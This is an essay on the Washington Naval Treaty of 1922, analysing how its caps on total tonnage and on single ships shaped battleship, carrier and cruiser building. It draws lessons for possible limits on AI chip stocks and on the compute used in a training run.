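# The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on total tonnage and on single ships, and what they imply for limits on AI chips and training runs

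## The 1922 treaty and its two kinds of limit

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit the size of their navies, and it took effect in August 1923. It contained two kinds of limit. A total cap limits the sum that a party may hold, so the United States could replace its old battleships with at most 525,000 tons of new ones. A unit cap limits any single item, so no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Battleships and aircraft carriers came under both caps. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines came under a unit cap alone, so a navy could build as many as it could pay for. The treaty can therefore help test whether an arms control agreement that limits a total must also limit the single item, and whether one that limits the single item can safely leave the total open.

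### The building race and the conference

Navies of the period measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried guns of battleship size but gave up armour for speed. In 1916 the United States began a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. Beiriger's *Building a Navy ‘Second to None’* traces the programme to the First World War, when events at sea strained American relations with both Britain and Germany. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that Japan's parliament voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain was preparing four ships of nearly 50,000 tons at about £10 million each, according to Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report to his government. By his figures, when the conference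 met the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction and had already spent $332 million on them, while Japan was building or ready to build fourteen. Salmond thought the spending had no natural end, because each new ship began to go out of date as soon as a rival started a more powerful one.

Governments struggled to pay for their navies. According to Somogyi and Blanton's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022), France and Italy had war damage to repair, and the American economy had gone from a wartime boom into a deep recession. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), from Teaching American History, estimates that Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, while the United States was spending less than a tenth. Senator William Borah of Idaho championed a resolution calling for talks, and President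 Warren Harding, reluctant at first, sent out the invitations.

Harding also told a friendly journalist that the United States would race if the others refused to settle. British and Japanese leaders expected to lose such a race. Austen Chamberlain, who ran the British Treasury, had little doubt that the Americans "would outstrip us", and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, thought his country "simply not up to it". Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, attribute the agreement largely to this fear of American building, along with domestic pressure on all three governments to spend less.

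Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a list of ships to destroy. His plan, printed by the Senate in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), would have stopped all capital-ship programmes, scrapped many older ships and barred new ones for ten years. The United States would give up 845,740 tons, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928. Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the number of ships at 66. The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, had recommended ceilings of a million tons each for the American and British battle fleets and 600,000 for the Japanese. Hughes proposed roughly half that, and the Board protested in vain, according to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991).

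Both sets of figures used the same ratio, 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Salmond points out that the conference could have based the ratio on the need for naval defence, which would have favoured Britain with its scattered empire, or on wealth, which would have favoured the United States. Hughes based it on the approximate strength of the existing fleets, including partly built ships, so the delegates did not have to argue about what each country deserved.

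Japan still objected. Katō publicly asked for slightly more than 60 percent of the larger fleets, and Hughes, in a telegram that the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, told his ambassador in Tokyo to do all he could to head off the demand. Japanese strategists doubted that a 60 percent fleet could win the Pacific battle they were planning for. Japan accepted the ratio in exchange for an article in which it, the United States and Britain agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet would therefore arrive in Japanese waters far from any strong base.

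Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had marked for scrapping, and gave up the older *Settsu* instead. The United States then finished two more battleships, and Britain gained the right to build two. These adjustments changed the cuts. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) gives the final figures as 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

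Hughes had left France and Italy for later. The Spectator (1921) reported that Aristide Briand, the French premier, praised the American plan but pointed out that his country's navy was extremely weak. Italy wanted equality with France and got it. France ratified the treaty with a reservation, declaring that the tonnage ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

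Hughes had proposed caps on total tonnage for those other kinds of ship. His plan allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons each of submarines, with three-fifths of those amounts for Japan. It limited a cruiser's guns to 8 inches but set no maximum weight for a single cruiser. The treaty instead set a maximum weight for each of these ships and no total. Salmond attributes the loss of the totals to the dispute over submarines. Britain asked the conference to abolish submarines, and the other powers refused. The British delegates then would not accept any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and other craft that could hunt them. They recalled that nine or ten German submarines at a time had tied down an average of at least three thousand British vessels during the war. Hughes had proposed no limit on naval aircraft, arguing that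 a country could readily adapt commercial ones.

### The limits in the treaty text

The table gives the limits from the *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). All weights are in tons.

| Category | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy | Largest single ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
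| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 (two ships per power up to 33,000) | 8 inches |
| All other warships | no total | no total | no total | no total | no total | 10,000 | 8 inches |

A category is a class of ship that a treaty defines and limits separately. For new construction, a capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A 9,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns would therefore have counted against its owner's capital-ship total. Delegates used the term "auxiliary vessels" for the cruisers, destroyers, submarines and other warships below both thresholds. Salmond also counted carriers as auxiliary vessels, but the treaty gave carriers their own limits.

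The treaty limited calibre, the inside diameter of a gun's barrel, separately from weight, so a designer could not save weight elsewhere in a battleship to fit guns larger than 16 inches.

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it displaces when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with the amount of coal or oil on board. To measure all new ships in the same condition, the treaty defined a "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with ammunition, provisions, stores and the crew's fresh water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A ton meant 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. Leaving out fuel favoured navies that had to steam long distances, because the fuel they carried for the voyage did not count. Ships already complete kept their old national ratings, which was one cause of the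 later disputes over measurement.

Each navy's total limit for capital ships equaled a whole number of ships at the maximum size of 35,000 tons. The Spectator (1921) reported that Hughes's plan had set maximum totals of 500,000 tons each for the American and British fleets. The final limit of 525,000 tons equaled fifteen ships of the maximum size, Japan's 315,000 equaled nine, and the 175,000 each for France and Italy equaled five. The limit on single ships was well below the 41,200-ton rating of Britain's *Hood*, which was already afloat. For carriers, the ratio among the three largest navies was again 5:5:3, but France and Italy were each allowed 44 percent of the American total, compared with a third for capital ships.

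The limits on total capital ship tonnage did not apply immediately. Article IV limited the tonnage of ships built to replace old ones, and a separate list named the ships each power could keep in the meantime. Britain's listed ships totaled 580,450 tons. Replacing four old ships with two new ones would reduce that to 558,950 tons, still about 6 percent over Britain's eventual cap. The American total began at 500,650 tons and rose to 525,850, while Japan's was 301,320.

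Auxiliary vessels were subject only to the limits in the bottom row. Article XI's 10,000-ton limit covered every "vessel of war", so Salmond was wrong to tell his government that destroyers and submarines had no limit on size. But the limit had no practical effect on them, because it was several times the weight of any destroyer or submarine then in service. It mattered only for cruisers, and navies soon built "treaty cruisers" right up to it.

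### The building pause, replacement and expiry

Hughes had asked for a complete ten-year stop in capital-ship construction, which contemporaries called the naval holiday. The treaty kept his end date and barred the powers from laying the keel of a new capital ship, the first step in building it, until 12 November 1931, but it made exceptions. Britain could begin its two new ships immediately, and France and Italy could begin new tonnage in 1927 and 1929. The United States could also finish two ships already under construction.

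After the pause, a power could replace a capital ship or carrier twenty years after its completion and could lay the new ship's keel from the seventeen-year mark, though the capital-ship tables sometimes set other dates. If a ship sank by accident, its owner could replace it immediately, within its total tonnage limit. Carriers already in service or under construction in November 1921 counted as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age.

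For the United States, Britain and Japan, the treaty also set a yearly timetable to 1942 of the ships each would begin, complete and scrap. Britain, for example, could lay down two in 1931, two in 1932 and one in 1933. The timetable counted every new ship as 35,000 tons and ended with fifteen American, fifteen British and nine Japanese ships. The treaty therefore fixed these three powers' number of ships as well as their total tonnage. France and Italy, with 175,000 tons each, reserved the right to divide their tonnage as they liked, into five ships of the largest size or a larger number of smaller ones.

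The treaty set rules for scrapping because a ship in reserve with its guns ashore could return to service. A power could sink a condemned ship, break it up or turn it into a target, keeping at most one target ship at a time. In the first wave of scrapping, it had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each ship useless for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. Making a ship useless meant removing the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and either the side armour or the main engines. In later years, work on scrapping an old ship had to start by the day its replacement was complete. Each power could instead convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, if they fitted within its total tonnage limit for carriers. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* under this rule.

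Other articles restricted ways around the caps. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship, but only for protection against aircraft and submarines. The American, British and Japanese fleets could not change their battleships' side armour or main guns, with one British exception. Shipyards in the five countries could not build warships above the unit caps for foreign customers. No power could sell or give a warship to another navy. In peacetime, the only preparation a power could make for converting merchant ships into warships was to stiffen their decks for 6-inch guns. The treaty provided no inspectors, but each power agreed to tell the others the name of every capital ship or carrier it meant to replace, the dates on which it authorised, began and completed the new one, and the new ship's displacement and main dimensions.

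The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936. Any power could end it for all five with two years' notice, which could take effect on that date at the earliest. The five would have to meet within a year of the treaty's end. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for changes to the treaty. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. If the other powers could not then agree on temporary changes, each of them could do the same.

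### The same question for AI

Governments could place both kinds of limit on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI chip is a processor that performs the many parallel calculations large AI models require. A training run produces such a model by having thousands of linked chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. This work is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a large run takes 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) or more. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. A total cap could limit the H100-equivalents that a country or company may hold, and a unit cap could limit the FLOP in any one training run. The naval record may help to show whether either cap would work without the other. The comparison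 is difficult because chips, unlike a battleship, can be regrouped, so their owner can use them all for one large run this month and for a hundred small ones the next.

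## What a limit on the total does and what a limit on each ship does

A navy can gain fighting power by building more ships or by building bigger ones. Governments can limit a fleet's total tonnage, the size of each ship, both or neither. The table shows what a navy would build in each case if it wanted the strongest possible battle fleet.

| Limits in force | What the navy builds | What its rival has to match |
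|---|---|---|
| None | As many ships as it can afford, each class larger than the last | Number and size |
| Total cap only | Fewer, larger ships, if large ships fight better ton for ton | Size, by scrapping some of its own smaller ships |
| Unit cap only | As many full-size ships as it can afford | Number |
| Both | A fixed number of full-size ships | The quality of each ship at the same weight |

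The three largest navies were building without limits in 1921. Hughes told the conference that their race would continue as long as they could afford it, because each country could claim the right to build whatever another had built.

A cap on total tonnage alone would have left the navies free to compete in ship size. Whether a navy would do so depends on how a ship's fighting value changes with its displacement. If value is proportional to displacement raised to some power *a*, a fleet of *n* equal ships with total tonnage *T* is worth *n* × (*T*/*n*)^*a*, which equals *T*^*a* × *n*^(1−*a*). If *a* is greater than 1, the fleet loses value as *n* rises, so the navy does best with a few very large ships. With *a* at 1.5 and a total of 525,000 tons, ten ships of 52,500 tons are worth about 22 percent more than fifteen of 35,000. If *a* is less than 1, the navy does better with many small ships,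 and a limit on each ship makes no difference to it. These values of *a* are only illustrations, and the true relationship may not be so smooth.

There were good reasons to think that *a* was above 1 for battleships. A heavier ship could carry guns that pierced its opponent's armour, and armour thick enough to stop its opponent's shells. Several weaker ships might do little damage to it, whatever their combined weight. Hansard (1927) records that the British government defined a capital ship as a warship of great displacement with the "maximum armament, protection and mobility" that one vessel could practically combine.

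France and its European allies proposed an even looser total cap at League of Nations talks that began in 1926. Each country would have received a single tonnage allowance to divide among all warship types as it chose. American and British delegates opposed the idea, Braisted writes, because it threatened the separate limits for each category. A country could have put most of its allowance into submarines, for example, and its rivals would not have known which kind of fleet to prepare for.

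A limit on each ship alone, which is all the 1922 treaty set for cruisers, removes the fear of a single overwhelming ship but doesn't stop the richer country from building more ships. Japan therefore had the most to gain from a limit on total tonnage. According to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022), Katō told his colleagues that Japan would benefit from keeping the much stronger Anglo-American powers tied to a 10:10:6 ratio. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* also describes Katō as willing to accept limits on Japan because they would shrink the American fleet.

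With both caps in force, each navy can work out the largest fleet it will have to face and the largest ship in it.

### How many ships the totals allowed

If *T* is the total cap and *d* is the unit cap, a navy can build *T*/*d* full-size ships, rounded down. Any leftover tonnage is only enough for a smaller ship. The final capital-ship totals were exact multiples of the unit cap, so they left no remainder.

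Hughes's first totals did not divide evenly into full-size ships. His 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain would have allowed fourteen, with 10,000 tons left over, and his 300,000 for Japan would have allowed eight, with 20,000 left over. Japan would then have had 60 percent of the United States' tonnage but only 57 percent as many full-size ships. The final totals allowed Japan nine ships to the United States' fifteen, which was 60 percent in both ships and tonnage. When a total covers only a few large items, rounding can shift the balance between the parties.

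The total determined how many full-size battleships France could have. Hughes argued that if France took the same 40 percent cut as the other three, it would have 102,000 tons, according to a December 1921 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. That would have been enough for two full-size battleships. Hughes offered 175,000 tons, enough for five, and told the French they could not hope for a better ratio if countries with abundant resources kept building.

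The delegates had more trouble with carriers, because each country wanted so few. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan, with no limit on the size of a single carrier. Papers Past's *Washington Conference* describes a committee meeting at the end of December where the Italian Admiral Acton objected that his country's allotment would cover only one ship. He asked for double the tonnage so that Italy could have two carriers and always keep one in commission. Admiral de Bon asked for three French carriers, two for European waters and one for the colonies. Katō also wanted three, totaling 81,000 tons.

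The committee gave them what they asked for or more. It settled on five ships and 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, three ships and 81,000 tons for Japan, and three ships and 60,000 tons each for France and Italy. Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum* adds that the French and Italian ships would be smaller than the 27,000 tons allowed to the others. The American, British and Japanese totals are exact multiples of 27,000 tons. They were 69 percent higher than Hughes had proposed, so in this category the delegates added a limit on each ship and loosened the limit on the total. The treaty set only the tonnages and let each navy choose its number of ships.

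Under the same total, a lower limit on each ship allows more ships of the maximum size. With a limit of 25,000 tons instead of 35,000, the United States and Britain could each have built twenty-one such capital ships instead of fifteen. Time reported in the mid-1930s that British governments had spent years arguing for the 25,000-ton limit while the Americans insisted on 35,000. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on arms limitation, rejected any reduction in the size of battleships. Braisted thinks Jones probably feared that smaller battleships would make Britain's other advantages at sea, including its worldwide bases and large merchant fleet, matter more.

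### Why the conference limited size as well

The ships that Hughes wanted to stop were much larger than those in service. The fifteen American ships under construction averaged 41,200 tons, according to figures in The Spectator. Hughes's plan gave averages of 43,000 tons for the four British ships and about 41,000 for seven Japanese ships. Salmond's figure for the British ships was higher, at nearly 50,000. The capital ships that the treaty let the navies keep averaged about 28,000 tons for the United States, 26,000 for Britain and 30,000 for Japan. A limit on total tonnage alone would have let each navy replace three old ships with two of the new size.

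In 1906 Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten 12-inch guns where most of them had four. Older fleets, including Britain's own, lost much of their value, and the main naval powers began again with ships of the new type. Navies remembered this, and a government that had just scrapped half its fleet under a treaty would not want a rival to use its remaining tonnage for another ship that devalued existing fleets.

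The limit of 35,000 tons suited this purpose. Japan's *Nagato* and *Mutsu* were rated at 33,800 tons and the American *Maryland* at 32,600, so a new ship could be only slightly heavier than the best ones already afloat. Only *Hood* already exceeded the limit. The limit also held down the price of each replacement, which mattered to governments that had just complained about ships costing £10 million each.

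Hughes had included the 35,000-ton maximum in his opening plan, but the first real test of it came from Britain.

### The bargain over Britain's two new battleships

Japan demanded to keep *Mutsu*, which would give it two of the newest and most powerful battleships. Hughes had meant each of the three navies to keep only one recently completed ship. He met privately with Katō and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, to settle the matter. The naval history website Navy General Board has reconstructed their talks from British minutes. On 12 December 1921, Hughes said that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would both have to build.

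The three men compared ships by whether their designs reflected the lessons of the Battle of Jutland, fought by the British and German fleets in 1916. On 13 December Hughes proposed that the United States finish two battleships already under construction. Balfour replied that Britain had nothing comparable, because its designers had begun *Hood* before Jutland and could only alter it afterwards. He asked to build two ships of the new British G3 design and offered to scrap more old ships in return. Katō had no instructions from Tokyo but was personally willing to agree.

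Hughes refused, objecting that the size and power of the G3s would upset the balance between the British and American fleets. He asked for a limit of 35,000 tons. The next day Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships if Britain could have its two G3s. Hughes wanted the battlecruiser *Tiger* scrapped too. After a second session that evening, Balfour gave up the G3s and accepted two ships of 35,000 tons, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

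Newspapers had reported the choice that week. One report in Papers Past said Britain could either build two "super-Hoods" or adopt a new type within the 35,000-ton limit. Another said opinion leaned towards the new type because super-Hoods would be "a class by themselves".

A limit on total tonnage would probably not have stopped Britain from building the G3s. The treaty rated the four old ships that Britain eventually gave up for *Nelson* and *Rodney* at a combined 91,500 tons. At Hughes's figure of 43,000 tons each, two G3s would have weighed 86,000 tons, so Britain's total would have fallen. At Salmond's higher figure, the total would have risen by a few thousand tons, which Britain could have offset by scrapping *Tiger*. Hughes needed the limit on each ship to stop Britain from exchanging several old ships, which were easy to give up, for two that no other navy could match.

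The settlement left Japan with two ships whose designs fully reflected the lessons of Jutland and the United States with three. Britain would have two, as well as *Hood*, which the Americans acknowledged was only "partly post-Jutland". Some American officers still thought that Britain had done better. In January 1923, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* reported one officer's complaint that Britain would have twenty capital ships to America's eighteen and a lead of about 33,000 tons, roughly the tonnage of one more ship. The officer did not expect true equality until both countries had replaced their old ships.

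### American carriers and a total that ran short

According to the U.S. Navy, the treaty's rule on conversions encouraged countries to turn hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them. The American conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, counted as 33,000 tons each. Together they took up almost half of the American carrier limit of 135,000 tons before the navy had designed any large carrier from scratch. The navy later counted another 3,000 tons on each ship under the allowance for modernisation.

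That left 69,000 tons. The navy could build two carriers of the maximum 27,000 tons and have 15,000 to spare, or it could build three of 23,000, four of 17,250 or five of 13,800. Its planners at first preferred five. A carrier's strength lay in its aircraft, and five flight decks could launch and recover more of them at once than two. The fleet would also lose a smaller share of its aircraft if it lost one ship. In terms of the earlier formula, they thought *a* was below 1 for carriers.

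The navy built one ship on this plan. *Ranger* entered service in 1934 at 14,500 tons, somewhat above the intended weight, and carried roughly as many aircraft as *Lexington*. It was also several knots slower, had little protection against bombs or torpedoes, and had difficulty operating aircraft in rough seas. The navy changed its mind before *Ranger* was finished and ordered *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* at 19,800 tons each, which gave them room for more powerful engines and better protection.

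Those three ships left 14,900 tons, too little for another *Yorktown*. The navy used the remainder for *Wasp*, a smaller carrier of 14,700 tons with weak protection below the waterline. All six carriers came to 134,800 tons, 200 below the limit. The navy had converted its first carrier, the small *Langley*, into a seaplane tender so that it no longer counted toward the limit.

The 27,000-ton limit on each ship had almost no influence on these decisions, because none of the four new ships came near it. The limit on total tonnage led the navy to build them smaller than it later wanted. After that limit had lapsed, the navy designed its next class of large carriers at 27,100 tons.

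### France's 70,000 tons

France had older battleships than the other navies and had built none during the war, so the treaty let it begin 35,000 tons of new capital ships in 1927 and another 35,000 in 1929. The combined 70,000 tons was enough for two battleships of the largest size allowed. French designers also studied smaller ships, and France could have built four of 17,500 tons or three of about 23,300 tons.

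France waited and then built for a particular opponent. Germany was outside the Washington treaty, but the peace settlement of 1919 limited its largest new ships to 10,000 tons. It began a class of fast, long-range warships, nominally of that weight, with 11-inch guns. Newspapers called them pocket battleships. France responded by building *Dunkerque*, begun in 1932, and *Strasbourg*, begun in 1934. At 26,500 tons each, they were easily capable of catching and defeating a pocket battleship, and they cost less than full-size battleships.

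Together they used 53,000 tons and left 17,000, less than half the tonnage of a full-size battleship. By then, a 1930 agreement had postponed the rest of France's replacements until after 1936. Italy had the same 70,000 tons and had not used any of it. In October 1934 it began two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons each, and France had no legal way to match them before the treaty expired. France laid down the 35,000-ton *Richelieu* anyway in October 1935, which brought its new construction to 88,000 tons, 18,000 more than it was allowed. Britain had agreed in June that Germany could build a much larger fleet, and the French government no longer felt bound by the limits.

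France's choice to build two smaller ships first would have left it at much less of a disadvantage once it had used its full 175,000 tons. After *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg* it still had 122,000 tons, enough for three full-size ships with 17,000 left over. It could still have had the five capital ships it planned, two of them about three-quarters of full size. The trouble came from timing, because France committed to its smaller ships early and Italy gained by waiting. Under a total cap, a country that commits early to small items cannot easily exchange them when a rival builds large ones. A rule requiring full-size ships would have avoided this mismatch, but France would then have had to pay for larger ships than it needed against Germany.

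### What happened to battleships by 1936

Hughes's plan had listed twenty-six new American, British and Japanese capital ships that builders had started work on or ordered materials for. Only three of them, *Mutsu*, *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, entered service as battleships. From the signing of the treaty to the end of 1936, the three largest navies laid down two capital ships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, neither over 35,000 tons. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) credits the agreement with averting a race in "monster capital ships" that resumed in the mid-1930s.

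The caps deserve only part of that credit. For most of the period, the building pause kept the three navies from laying keels, first until 1931 and then, under the 1930 agreement, until the end of 1936. None of them ever built the replacement fleet that the totals allowed, so nobody can say how well the paired caps would have restrained navies that were free to build up to them. Carriers are a better test because they had no general building pause, and the limit on total carrier tonnage shaped American decisions for more than a decade.

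The limit on each ship itself directly reduced the size of *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and it appears to have restrained Japan too. In November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired, Japan laid down *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. Japan could not hope to build as many battleships as the United States, so it built larger ones.

The limit on total tonnage did not settle disputes about quality, because two fleets of equal weight could still be unequal in battle. Braisted reports that in 1925 the US Navy's General Board opposed a longer pause in building because it believed American battleships were fewer and slower than the British ones and had shorter-ranged guns.

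### Whether money would have stopped the race anyway

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. In 1919 the British cabinet told its armed forces to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and deep cuts to the navy followed. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget and satisfy a powerful peace movement. Katō, who had designed Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, admitted that there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and wanted to drop the plan when he could.

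The British case fits this argument well. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain formally ordered its four G3s a few weeks before the conference only to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. If so, the treaty stopped four ships that Britain was not going to finish.

It fits the United States less well. Hughes told the conference that some of the American ships were from 60 to more than 80 percent complete. Congress might have cancelled the ships that builders had barely started, but abandoning those close to completion would have saved much less. The battleship *Washington* was about three-quarters finished when work stopped, and the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

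Costlow's own evidence includes an exchange during the talks in which Katō asked senior navy officials in Tokyo whether to accept a ratio below the 70 percent they considered essential. They replied that if the conference failed, a building competition "far keener than at present" would follow, and that Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers. So although they had good reason to want lower spending, they did not expect poverty to stop the race.

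After 1922 the same governments paid for types of warship whose total tonnage was not capped. By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen cruisers of the largest permitted type under construction, and Japan was building or planning eight, according to Braisted. The British ships alone came to up to 130,000 tons, the weight of almost four full-size battleships. Governments might not have spent that money on battleships instead, since cruisers were much cheaper and could be built a few at a time. But general war-weariness cannot explain why work on battleships almost stopped while work on cruisers grew.

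The United States was more frugal, and Congress often restrained its navy more than the treaty did. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966) concludes that the treaty's limits were easier to bear than "Congressional neglect". The treaty may have contributed to that neglect. Costlow notes that Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships that the next conference might abolish, and quotes a study that found the British Admiralty in a similar position over carriers. Japan built faster than the United States between 1921 and 1938, so American thrift alone would probably not have restrained the Japanese without a treaty.

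Even governments that wanted to save money on battleships sought an agreement to do it together. At a 1927 conference in Geneva, Britain proposed keeping battleships in service longer before replacing them. The Spectator's *Naval Limitation* estimated that this would save Britain about £42 million over ten years. Britain could have delayed its own replacements alone, but it would have risked falling behind if the others built theirs on time.

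A tight budget acts like a limit on the total but does not limit the size of each ship, since a navy with little money can still spend it on one very large ship. If Costlow is right that the governments of 1922 could not have afforded a longer race, the tonnage totals may have added little to the limits their treasuries would have imposed anyway. The 35,000-ton limit on each battleship would still have mattered, because Britain could have built two G3s instead of *Nelson* and *Rodney* if it had found the money for two ships.

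## Cruisers under a limit on each ship and none on the total

Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet, protected merchant ships and hunted the enemy's, often alone and far from help. By the First World War they normally weighed 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994). The treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns were well above those figures. By 1927 all five navies were building cruisers up to those limits.

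### Where 10,000 tons and 8 inches came from

During the war Britain designed the *Hawkins* class to make long searches for German raiders that attacked merchant ships. These cruisers weighed 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, traces the treaty's limit to them, and rounding up their two figures gives its 10,000 tons and 8 inches. The treaty treated any larger or more heavily armed warship as a capital ship, so under a lower limit Britain would have needed an exception for its newest cruisers or had to count them in its battleship total.

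The United States had its own reasons for choosing these figures. American officers in London during the war had admired the *Hawkins* design, and the navy's planners proposed something similar. Fanning writes that in 1920 Rear Admiral Thomas Badger gave the General Board a plan for ten "scout cruisers" of 10,000 tons. According to Friedman's *British Cruisers*, the Board recommended a larger number that year, thirty such ships with 8-inch guns in three years. In January 1920 Admiral Mayo of the US Navy had told a British officer that a smaller cruiser could not carry enough fuel for Pacific distances. The American government showed little interest, and even a request for five ships failed in 1921.

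Hughes's opening plan limited a cruiser's guns but not its weight. In December 1921, on the General Board's advice, he proposed maximums of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. These limits matched the ship his own navy had wanted and failed to get. Nobody had to scrap or redesign a cruiser to comply, which helps explain why they survived when the proposed limits on total cruiser tonnage did not.

### Why there was no total

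Hughes had treated the smaller ships as a separate problem. In his telegram to Tokyo defending the battleship ratio, published by the U.S. State Department, he wrote that lighter craft and submarines "can form the subject of separate consideration". The conference took up these vessels in late December, when France accepted a limit of 175,000 tons on its capital ships but refused to accept less than 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary vessels.

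France would have had as much submarine tonnage as Hughes had proposed for Britain and the United States, but only a third of their battleship tonnage. According to The Spectator (1922), Balfour told the conference that a submarine fleet so out of proportion to France's battle fleet could only be meant for sinking merchant ships. He said Britain must keep the right to build whatever auxiliary craft it thought necessary. The French delegate, Albert Sarraut, hinted that France felt hurt because the three largest powers had fixed its tonnage without regard to its "manifest needs". According to a January 1922 report in Papers Past, Admiral G. A. Ballard, who had directed British naval operations during the war, wrote in a London newspaper that Britain might have to study the French fleet as a possible enemy.

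France received most of the blame for the lack of a limit on total cruiser tonnage. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* calls this not entirely fair, because France was not alone in opposing a ban on submarines. Fanning thinks that only an American guarantee of French security could have resolved the dispute, and the United States refused to give one.

Britain also had its own reason to avoid a limit on total cruiser tonnage. Its navy believed it needed about seventy cruisers to police the empire, a figure that Weapons and Warfare traces to Admiral John Jellicoe's tour of the empire in 1919 and 1920. The wartime record gave the claim some support. Friedman reports that in July 1918 the convoys between North America and Europe, and some other Atlantic traffic, needed at least seventy ocean escorts, though these included armed merchant ships as well as cruisers.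 A worldwide convoy system would have needed about 150.

Hughes had offered Britain 450,000 tons for cruisers and destroyers together, which was too little for a fleet with seventy cruisers. At 6,000 tons each, the cruisers would have taken up 420,000 tons and left room for perhaps thirty destroyers. At 10,000 tons each, the cruisers alone would have exceeded the total by 250,000 tons. Balfour had asked for a free hand in cruisers on 15 November, several weeks before the French made their demand, so the quarrel over submarines gave Britain a strong public argument for something it already wanted. If France had given way, Britain and the United States would probably have openly disputed cruiser numbers then, as they did at Geneva in 1927.

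### How the largest cruiser became the standard one

An 8-inch shell weighed about 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell about 100. The 6-inch gun could reach 20,000 yards, but crews corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed. At that distance they could reliably see only the splashes of 7.5-inch and larger shells, according to Frederic Dreyer, a British gunnery officer whose papers Friedman describes. Recent trials had also suggested that 6-inch shells could not stop a well-designed enemy cruiser.

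If one navy builds a cruiser with 8-inch guns that is at least as fast as its rivals' 6-inch cruisers, its captain can stay at a distance where the 8-inch guns hit and the 6-inch guns do not. A 6-inch cruiser will probably lose unless it escapes, and on a distant trade route no other ship is near enough to help. A rival navy can no longer safely send a 6-inch cruiser alone anywhere the 8-inch ship might reach, so it orders 8-inch ships too.

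Once both navies have cruisers with 8-inch guns, they compete on the number of guns, armour and speed. Improving any of these adds weight, so both navies build each ship up to the weight limit. Under a total cap of 300,000 tons, a navy would have to choose between thirty cruisers of 10,000 tons and forty of 7,500. Without a total cap, building a larger ship doesn't reduce the tonnage left for other ships, so its only drawback is its price.

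Dreyer described much of this before the Washington conference. In 1921 he wrote that no 6-inch cruiser could effectively fight an 8-inch one, and he regretted that Britain had started the trend with the *Hawkins* class. He listed designs from 7,500 to 10,000 tons and preferred a 7,500-ton ship with four 8-inch guns, because he feared that a larger British ship would lead other navies to build even larger ones.

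American doctrine led more directly to the same result. The General Board held that a ship should carry the heaviest armament possible for its size, and argued that the side with more heavy guns had won every action of the war. A 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have broken this rule. The Board also wanted its ships to outgun British treaty cruisers, so that they could patrol freely unless they met a battlecruiser. According to StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, American designers came to treat the treaty's upper limit as a minimum.

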